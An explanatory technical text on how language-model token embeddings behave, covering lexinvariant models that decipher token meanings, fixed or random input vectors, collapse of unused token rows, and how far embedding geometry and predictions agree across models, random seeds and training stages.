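A lexinvariant model can still infer what a token stands for from the pattern of its repetitions. Huang and colleagues give the example of a language with only two texts, "ababab" and "babbbb", which are equally common. If the model is given "aba", the text could be "ababab", or it could be "babbbb" with the letters exchanged, which is "abaaaa". The next letter is therefore equally likely to be "a" or "b". If it is "b", only "ababab" fits, so the letter after that must be "a".

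For a real language, the ideal calculation treats the text as a cipher and every permutation π as a possible key:

p′(x_{n+1} | x_1, …, x_n) = Σ_π P(π | x_1, …, x_n) · p(π⁻¹(x_{n+1}) | π⁻¹(x_1), …, π⁻¹(x_n))

The second factor is an ordinary prediction for the text deciphered with key π, where p is the true distribution of the language. The first factor is the probability that π is the right key. By Bayes' rule, each new token multiplies a key's weight by the token's predicted probability under that key, so keys that turn the text into gibberish soon lose almost all their weight.

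Huang and colleagues prove that these predictions converge to those of the true distribution. They measure the L1 distance between the two at each position, which is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of size d and a text of length T, the average distance is at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ, provided that

T ≥ (d / ε⁴) · polylog(d, 1/ε, 1/δ)

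where polylog stands for a product of powers of logarithms. The required length grows roughly in proportion to the vocabulary, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by about 16. The result holds for any language. It doesn't require the model to find the one right key, because keys that remain plausible after a long text mostly agree about what comes next.

The theorem describes an ideal calculation over every possible key, not a trained network, and its bound is very loose for short texts. A simpler argument gives a more informative bound. One of the d! keys is right, so p′ gives any text at least 1/d! of its true probability, and the total extra surprise is at most log(d!). For a vocabulary of 128 characters, this is 496 nats, or 0.97 nats per character over a text of 512 characters. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it is about 300,000 nats, which is too large to be a useful limit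 for a text of 512 tokens.

### Perplexity and cipher keys

The trained models had 150 million parameters and read sequences of 512 tokens. On the Pile, a large mixture of English text and code, the character-level model's perplexity was about nine times that of a standard model early in the text. Near the end of the context, it was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for the standard model. Huang and colleagues call this "almost comparable", although it was 69% higher. The gap shrank much more slowly with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, because few tokens recur within such a short text. It shrank faster on code than on Wikipedia articles, presumably because code has a more rigid structure.

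To test whether the model was deciphering its input, Huang and colleagues froze it and trained a small probe to identify the real character from the last layer's vector. They then gave the model English text in which a cipher had swapped the lowercase letters, and took a majority vote of the probe's answers over 100 characters. The keys recovered at the end of each text had an average precision of 99.6% over 1,000 texts. In one example, "z" replaced "b" in a story about a man who loses his "zat". The probe's predictions soon narrowed to b, h, c and m, but settled on b only near the end.

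Like any probe result, this is only a correlation. But the input vectors were random, so the layers must have computed the letters' identities from the context.

Lexinvariant training also helped with tasks that use tokens only as symbols. In one task, the prompt lists pairs of symbols and the model has to recall the partner of a given symbol. With 32,000 tokens, the lexinvariant model trained on the Pile scored 92.1% and the standard model 21.5%. But most of these symbols were rare tokens. When Huang and colleagues chose common tokens more often, the standard model's score rose to 61.2%, while the lexinvariant model's hardly changed. Poorly trained vectors for rare tokens may explain part of the original difference, although common symbols are also easier to guess.

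Huang and colleagues acknowledge that complete lexinvariance is impractical for general use because the context would have to define every word. They also trained a model on text in which each token had a 20% chance of being exchanged for another. On the BIG-bench collection of tasks, this training was 25% more likely to improve a score than to lower it.

#### Learned vectors without fixed meanings

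A model can also learn to treat tokens as variables when their vectors are stable but their meanings change. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-layer transformer trained on sequences of 200 statements such as "ab=c". The letters stood for elements of small mathematical groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two elements. The element each letter stood for could change from one sequence to the next, so the vector for "a" could not encode a lasting meaning.

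The model reached almost perfect accuracy, even when neither "ab" nor "ba" had appeared before the question, and on eight-element groups that were not in its training data. When the answer was already in the text, a single attention head did most of the copying. Todd and colleagues transplanted that head's output into texts where copying was impossible, which raised the probability of the copied answer by an average of 0.91. The model also learned to recognise the element that leaves others unchanged and to rule out impossible answers. Its accuracy was only about 60% when it had to chain several statements together.

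### Variables that can change names

In logic and code, some names are arbitrary and others are not. A variable can be x or y without changing a formula's meaning, but "and" has to remain "and". Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol (2024), in *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, therefore randomise only part of the vectors for variables. With L_j for the learned numbers of ordinary token j, the rows are

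ordinary token j: (L_j, 0)

variable i: (α, β_i)

All variables share the learned part α, which can signal to the layers that a token is a variable. The random part β_i only distinguishes one variable from another. Training rescales both parts so that neither dominates, and draws new values of β_i at every step. Adding a variable to the finished model requires only another random draw. As in the lexinvariant models, the output rows are the same as the input rows.

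Işık and colleagues tested this on linear temporal logic, which describes how statements become true or false over time. A formula might require a to be true now and b at the next step, so "a, then b" is a solution. Renaming a and b to c and d in both the formula and the solution produces an alpha-equivalent pair, which differs from the original only in its variable names.

To measure how much a model depends on the names, Işık and colleagues rename the variables of one problem in several ways, run the model on each version and undo the renaming in its answers. If P is the set of versions and U the set of distinct answers that remain, then

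alpha-covariance = 1 − (|U| − 1) / (|P| − 1)

For example, a formula with two variables and three available names has 3 × 2 = 6 versions. If the model's six answers reduce to two distinct answers, the alpha-covariance is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. It would be 1 if all six agreed and 0 if they all differed.

The measure does not account for whether the answers are correct, and it gives 0.8 whether they split five to one or three to three. A formula can also have several solutions, so a model may score poorly even if all its answers are correct.

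In one experiment, the variables in the training solutions always first appeared in the same order, which gave the models a misleading pattern to learn. These are the results on normal test problems:

| Model | Correct solutions | Alpha-covariance with five variables |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned vectors | 34.1% | 0.41 |
| Learned vectors, with variables randomly renamed in training | 98.0% | 0.99 |
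| Shared and random parts | 95.9% | 0.98 |

Random renaming during training worked slightly better here than the special vectors, and it needs no change to the model. The special vectors did better on problems with more variables than the training data. After training on formulas with at most five variables, the model with special vectors solved 90.8% of a test set with up to ten, considerably more than the model trained with random renaming. Işık and colleagues report that on a simple copying task, the model with special vectors trained on 20 different characters and made no errors in a test with 160.

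The model with special vectors was still sensitive to names. With ten variables, its alpha-covariance was 0.28, about the same as that of a model trained on ten variables with ordinary vectors. The method also requires training from scratch and a list of the interchangeable tokens. Işık and colleagues don't recommend it for natural language, and point out that even in code, readers get information from names such as "electricity bill" and "water bill" that they wouldn't get from an arbitrary symbol.

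### Arbitrary vectors that never change

The layers can learn associations with a constant vector even if it encodes nothing about the word. In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) drew each token string in a standard font, shrank the image to 32 by 32 pixels, converted it into an input vector and kept that vector fixed while the layers trained. Unusually, this network receives information about a token's spelling directly.

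A model with 500 million parameters reached about the same training loss with these pictures as with a trainable table. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects with four options per question, it scored 22.29% with the pictures and 11.37% with the table. Guessing would score 25%, so these results can't show which version reasons better. Bochkov attributes the difference to "representational interference", a conflict between learning a token's form and its meaning in the same vector.

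In a smaller model, Bochkov replaced the pictures with random black and white pixels. The model still learned, but 5 to 10 times more slowly. This may be partly because the pictures of "dog" and "dogs" resemble each other, while their noise patterns don't.

#### Binary codes in a larger model

*Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (Bochkov, 2026) tested the idea in a more informative way, using vectors with almost no content. Bochkov wrote each token's ID as a 16-digit binary number and repeated the digits 128 times to fill a vector of 2,048 numbers. For example, ID 770 is 0000001100000010 in binary, and 771 differs only in the last digit. All the models had separate output rows, which were trained as usual.

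He trained five models with 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters, each on 100 billion prediction targets. One used a learned input table and another used the plain codes. The other three scrambled the codes without merging any two, added a layer, or rescaled the codes to a common length. PIQA and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning, on which guessing scores 50% and 25%, respectively. In LAMBADA, the model must supply the last word of a passage without being given options.

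| Input vectors | HellaSwag | PIQA | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 57.79% | 72.69% | 47.72% |
| Plain codes | 52.40% | 70.51% | 42.75% |
| Scrambled codes | 51.44% | 71.16% | 42.29% |
| Plain codes, one more layer | 52.85% | 70.46% | 42.85% |
| Rescaled codes | 53.34% | 71.49% | 44.52% |

With fixed codes, the model scored a few points lower than with a learned table but kept most of its ability. Scrambling the codes made little difference, so the layers evidently don't need any particular assignment of codes to words. More training didn't close the gap. On LAMBADA, the plain codes were 3.3 points behind the learned table about halfway through training and 5.0 points behind at the end.

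Bochkov trained each of these models only once, so small differences between the codes mean little. In a separate study of smaller models, with three runs per design, the plain codes had a slightly lower average perplexity than the learned table (2.36 compared with 2.44), but the difference was smaller than the spread among runs of the same design. All the large models scored close to chance on MMLU, and the learned table did better on most of the other tests, so the larger experiment doesn't support the earlier claim about interference. It also can't show whether any loss in performance came from keeping the vectors fixed or from limiting them to 16 digits. A fixed table of 2,048 random numbers per token might do better.

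Freezing embeddings may hurt performance more when it includes the output rows. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) found considerably worse loss on ordinary web text when they froze the embeddings of small transformers. Their models use tied embeddings, so the output rows were frozen too, whereas Bochkov's output rows could still learn.

### Changing vectors in a finished model

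When a token keeps the same vector throughout training, the layers learn to rely on that vector, even if it was chosen arbitrarily. Swapping the binary codes for " cat" and " dog" in one of Bochkov's trained models would therefore give the layers the wrong word's code, just as swapping two input rows would give an ordinary model's layers the wrong vector. In a lexinvariant model, the same swap amounts to another random draw, which its layers were trained to handle.

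A model's ability to learn from arbitrary vectors is therefore not evidence that a model that has already been trained can cope with new ones, and Wu and colleagues' models recovered only partly after their tokens were swapped. The deciphering results also don't apply to ordinary models, which gained only a few points from a consistent cipher in the prompt.

The ability to handle unfamiliar tokens can also disappear during training. Lazić and colleagues trained ten-layer models on logic puzzles and then tested them with symbols that had never occurred in training. Standard models failed, partly because they had learned never to output these tokens. The tokens' rows had also become nearly identical, which made several unknown symbols hard to tell apart. For simple gradient descent, Lazić and colleagues prove that each step multiplies the distance between two unused output rows by at most

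1 − ηλ + ηr²p

where η is the learning rate, λ the strength of weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero), r the maximum length of the network's final vector and p the highest probability that the model gives to either token. Once the model has learned that these tokens never occur, p is tiny and the rows move together.

Freezing the embeddings prevented this, as did replacing them with new random ones every 100 steps, if the training puzzles used enough different symbols. But when the replacements stopped after 10,000 steps, standard models lost the ability again. Models with an extra attention step for copying input vectors mostly kept it.

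Gemma 3, a released model, shows a similar effect. Its vocabulary includes 99 unused tokens that developers can assign their own meanings. In the 1-billion-parameter version, these tokens' vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned this version on logic puzzles with different kinds of variable names. It took about 5,000 steps to reach about 90% accuracy with the unused tokens, but under 500 with letters or English adjectives, despite the associations those already had.

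## How far embeddings agree across training stages, runs and models

Training an ordinary model again from a different random start gives "dog" a different vector, so it is more useful to compare how the vectors within each model relate to one another. These relations are very similar across some released models, but in one set of small experiments they changed visibly when only the random start changed.

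### Why the coordinates can't be compared

Suppose someone applies the same rotation R to every row of a model's embedding tables. They also adjust the layers so that each one undoes the rotation when it reads a vector and applies it again when it writes one. (Some models need further changes to the steps that normalise vectors.) The network then does the same calculation in a rotated coordinate system. Its final vector is hR instead of h, and the output row for token j is U_j R. Rotations preserve dot products, so

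(hR) · (U_j R) = h · U_j

Every token keeps its score, and every text keeps its probability. With vectors of two numbers, a quarter turn looks like this:

| Word | Original vector | After a quarter turn |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) |
| "puppy" | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) |
| "piano" | (−3, 4) | (−4, −3) |

The rotation changes every coordinate but leaves every cosine the same. All the vectors have length 5, so the cosine between "dog" and "puppy" is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0.96 before the rotation, and it is still 0.96 afterward. The cosine between "dog" and "piano" stays at 0, and the one between "puppy" and "piano" stays at 0.28. Comparing the two columns directly would be badly misleading, because the new vector for "dog" is identical to the old one for "piano".

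Embeddings start from random values with no preferred orientation, so each training run can end up with a different one. *Second-Order Word Embeddings from Nearest Neighbor Topological Features* (2017) notes that researchers have linked single coordinates to groups of related words, but these links vary from study to study.

### Comparing cosines instead

Two real training runs don't differ by an exact rotation, so their cosines differ too. To measure how much, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, took the same N tokens from each model and calculated the cosine between every pair:

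D_ij = (e_i · e_j) / (‖e_i‖ ‖e_j‖)

They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the entries of two models' matrices. This works even if the models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions. A high correlation means that pairs of tokens that are relatively similar in one model tend to be relatively similar in the other.

But two models' cosines can differ even when their correlation is 1. In the example above, the cosines are 0.96, 0 and 0.28. If the same three pairs had cosines of 0.58, 0.10 and 0.24 in a second model, the correlation would be 1, because each value is half the first model's plus 0.10. Yet "dog" and "puppy" would be much less alike in the second model.

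### Models from the same family

Lee and colleagues used 20,000 randomly chosen tokens, which form about 200 million pairs. They compared four sizes of GPT-2, five of Llama 3 and three of Gemma 2, always within a family, whose models share a tokenizer. Most of the correlations were high, except in Gemma 2, which they could not explain without knowing more about its training.

The correlation between each Llama 3 base model and its instruction-tuned version was close to 1. Instruction tuning therefore hardly changes the overall arrangement of the token vectors, and most of the change in behaviour probably comes from the layers. Large changes to a few tokens, such as the markers that separate turns in a chat, might still not show up in a correlation over 200 million pairs.

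In the three Llama 3 models with untied embeddings, the output rows agreed well with those of other models, but the input rows didn't. Lee and colleagues don't explain this. One possible reason is that input rows get fewer updates than output rows, so they may keep more of their random starting values. Early in training, the input rows of the untied OLMo-1B did move less, though Llama 3 trained for far longer.

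These comparisons also don't measure how much embeddings change when someone repeats a training run. *Word Embeddings* (2020) defines instability as the variation between vectors trained independently with the same technique on the same text. The models in a family differ in size, and Lee and colleagues could only assume that the models' training texts largely overlap. Developers may also build one model in a family from another, which would account for some of the agreement.

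#### Neighbourhoods

A token's ten nearest neighbours make up only about 0.05% of its pairs in a sample of 20,000, so the overall correlation says little about them. Lee and colleagues therefore also approximated each vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, choosing the weights W_ij that minimise

‖e_i − Σ_j W_ij e_j‖², with Σ_j W_ij = 1

For example, if a token has the vector (3, 2) and its two neighbours have (4, 1) and (1, 4), the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Rotating, rescaling or shifting all the vectors together leaves these weights unchanged.

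For most tokens, the weights were very similar across models. This was also true in Gemma 2 and for the input rows of Llama 3, so neighbourhoods can agree even when the overall arrangement differs. Some tokens scored 0, meaning they had entirely different neighbours in the two models. Lee and colleagues suggest that these may be under-trained tokens whose vectors are still random.

For each of 500 tokens, Lee and colleagues also counted the directions needed to capture 95% of the variation among its 1,200 nearest neighbours. In the medium-sized GPT-2, the count was 508 for "56", whose neighbours were mostly other numbers, and 635 for the fragment "oit", whose neighbours had little in common. Random vectors averaged about 605. The counts correlated well between models within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, but not within the Gemma 2 family.

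### The same data with a different seed

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, including the starting weights. In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) trained small networks on arithmetic and changed only the seed. Across ten seeds, the number tokens ended up in visibly different arrangements for both ordinary and modular addition.

Their explanation is easiest to follow for modular addition. The network receives two numbers from 1 to 40 and has to output their sum plus 1, wrapping around after 40. If only one of the numbers is known, every answer is equally likely, so how often each answer occurs with a number can't distinguish that number from another. To tell numbers apart, the network has to learn from the joint probabilities of the answer and the other number.

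Yao and colleagues split these joint probabilities into waves of different frequencies, as one might split a sound into pitches. Each frequency k gives every number a vector. For this task, the cosine between the vectors for numbers a and b works out as

cos(2πk(a − b) / 40)

At k = 1, the number 1 is closest to 2 and 40, as on a clock face with 40 hours. At k = 19, 1 is closest to 20 and 22, and its cosine with 2 is −0.99. In one run, the embeddings formed the k = 19 ring, in which 20 follows 1 and 39 follows 20. At k = 11, the number after 1 would be 12.

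For each seed, Yao and colleagues looked for the frequency above 10 whose cosines best matched those of the trained embeddings. The best-matching frequency varied with the seed, and a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings closely resembled the same plot of that frequency's vectors. The random start therefore seems to determine which of several patterns in the data is strongest in the embeddings.

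Multiplying every number by 11 or 19 (modulo 40) rearranges the numbers without changing how they add up, so the rings for 11 and 19 suit modular addition equally well, and the data can't favour either one. This symmetry can't fully explain why the arrangements varied, because they also varied for ordinary addition, which lacks it.

English has much less symmetry of this kind, because swapping "dog" and "piano" throughout a large collection of text would not leave normal English. Yao and colleagues counted which tokens followed which in 36 billion tokens of text. Even without a trained model, these counts placed numbers roughly in order and the days of the week in a circle. Two models trained on the same text share this structure, which may be why language models agree more than the arithmetic networks did.

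The two studies differ in too many other ways to settle the matter. Yao and colleagues used unusually small starting weights and a few dozen tokens, and they matched each run to a frequency instead of correlating the runs with one another. A better comparison would apply Lee and colleagues' method to the same language model trained from several random seeds.

#### Changes within one run

Relations between tokens also change during training. In the networks trained on ordinary addition, the numbers first formed an ordered line, and later the odd and even numbers separated.

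Yao and colleagues also trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters and tracked its 200 most frequent tokens. Early in training, the correlation between the tokens' embedding cosines and the similarity of their next-token counts rose quickly from almost zero to a peak, then fell gradually to a stable level above zero. At first, two tokens had similar embeddings largely because the same tokens tended to follow them. Later, the embeddings also reflected combinations with earlier words in the text. This was a single run, but it suggests that the near-perfect agreement between base and instruction-tuned models doesn't extend back to the early stages of training.

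### Agreement in predictions

Researchers can avoid the problem of rotations altogether by comparing what models predict. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, did this with Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, using five seeds for each size. They gave the models the same passages and measured the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of models with different seeds. Agreement between the seeds didn't rise steadily:

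| Training steps | Predictions | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 16 | Nearly equal probability for every token | Almost constant |
| 16 to 256 | Approach the overall frequency of each token | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Start to depend on the context | Falls sharply |
| After 2,000 | Make more use of distant context | Rises slowly in larger models |

All the models kept getting better at predicting text, even while their predictions were diverging. The smallest models' predictions never converged again, and at the end of training they agreed about as much as they had before it began.

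The models agreed much more when the next token in the text was frequent. When it was rare, they agreed less at the end of training than before it began. They also disagreed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on words such as "the" and "of". The probability of " barks" after "The dog" may therefore depend noticeably on the seed, at least in models this small. A researcher studying what a model learns from a given text should repeat the measurement over several runs.

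Fehlauer and colleagues didn't compare the models' embedding tables, so their results can't show whether the token vectors became more or less similar in the same phases. Two models can make the same predictions with differently arranged vectors if their layers differ too.

### Unstable neighbours in static word vectors

Researchers had found the same problem in static word vectors. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, measured a word's stability as the overlap between its lists of ten nearest neighbours in two sets of vectors. They used the popular word2vec method to train three sets of vectors on arts articles from the *New York Times*. On average, two lists for "international" shared four words, a stability of 40%. Only "metropolitan" and "national" were in all three lists. One list included "philadelphia" and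 "folk", and another "jazz" and "institute".

Many words that occurred 100 to 200 times in the training text were also unstable. More frequent words tended to be more stable, but frequency explained almost no additional variation in a statistical model that included part of speech, subject area, training method and other factors. The model explained only about 30% of the variation in stability. These results aren't directly comparable with the Pythia results, which seem to conflict with them, because Wendlandt and colleagues looked at neighbours instead of predictions and their model also covered pairs of vector sets trained on different texts or with different methods.

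The choice of training text can affect embeddings more than the random seed does. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, trained 50 models for each combination of four methods, six collections of text and three ways of preparing the text. They left the documents unchanged, shuffled them, or drew a random sample in which some documents appeared several times and others not at all. Shuffling added little to the variation the methods already produced, but sampling added much more, especially in small collections.

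The nearest neighbours of "abortion" in rulings from a US appeals court varied with the sample of documents used to train the model. In one sample they concerned dates, viability and surgery; in another, jails, visits and pain; and in a third, family members and parts of the body. Someone who trained only one model could easily have mistaken its list for the court's view of abortion. Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging cosine similarities over models trained on about 20 random samples of the documents.

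These percentages aren't comparable to Lee and colleagues' correlations. A list of ten neighbours has a sharp cutoff, so if the tenth and eleventh words have cosines of 0.501 and 0.500, a very small change can swap them. The list can therefore change a lot while the correlation over all pairs stays high. The collections were also tiny compared with the training text of a modern language model.

Later layers can also compensate for unstable vectors. Wendlandt and colleagues used word2vec vectors as input to a network that labels parts of speech. The network labelled 95.5% of words correctly when training could change the vectors, compared with 85.0% when they were fixed, and the vectors of less stable words generally moved further. *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings* (2020) measures the effect of instability more directly, as the share of a task's predictions that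 change when a developer trains the same kind of model on a different set of vectors.

### Similar geometry and what the model can do

An association that shows up in the geometry of the embeddings may have little effect on a model's output, because a model can't always use a well-organised embedding table. Yao and colleagues trained a network with an attention step but no feed-forward step on modular addition. Its number vectors developed a clear mathematical structure, much like those in the feed-forward network, but only the feed-forward network learned to do the sums.

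Lee and colleagues' experiments with steering vectors are stronger evidence that shared geometry matters for behaviour. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal vectors to encourage or discourage a kind of response, such as flattery or refusal. Using the output rows of 100,000 tokens, they fitted a linear map A from one model's space to another's. They then multiplied a steering vector v from the first model by A and added the result to an internal vector in the second:

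h′ = h + αAv

where α sets the strength. In most cases, vectors from the Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters affected the 8-billion-parameter model's answers in much the same way as its own steering vectors did. Transferred vectors also reduced toxic text in GPT-2 about as well as the original ones.

This causal test shows that directions inside one model correspond to directions in another, and that the output rows contain enough information to match them. But the steering vectors came from the layers and were applied there, so the test can't show that flattery, or barking, is stored in any token's embedding row. The map is also essential, because without it a vector copied from one model to another could end up in the wrong place, as the rotated "dog" landed on "piano".

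High agreement also doesn't predict what an edit will do. Suppose someone swaps the rows for " cat" and " dog" in a copy of a Llama 3 model and compares the copy with the original on 20,000 tokens that include both words. The swap affects about 40,000 of the 200 million pairwise cosines, or 0.02%, so the correlation stays very close to 1 even though " dog" now selects the vector that the model learned for " cat".
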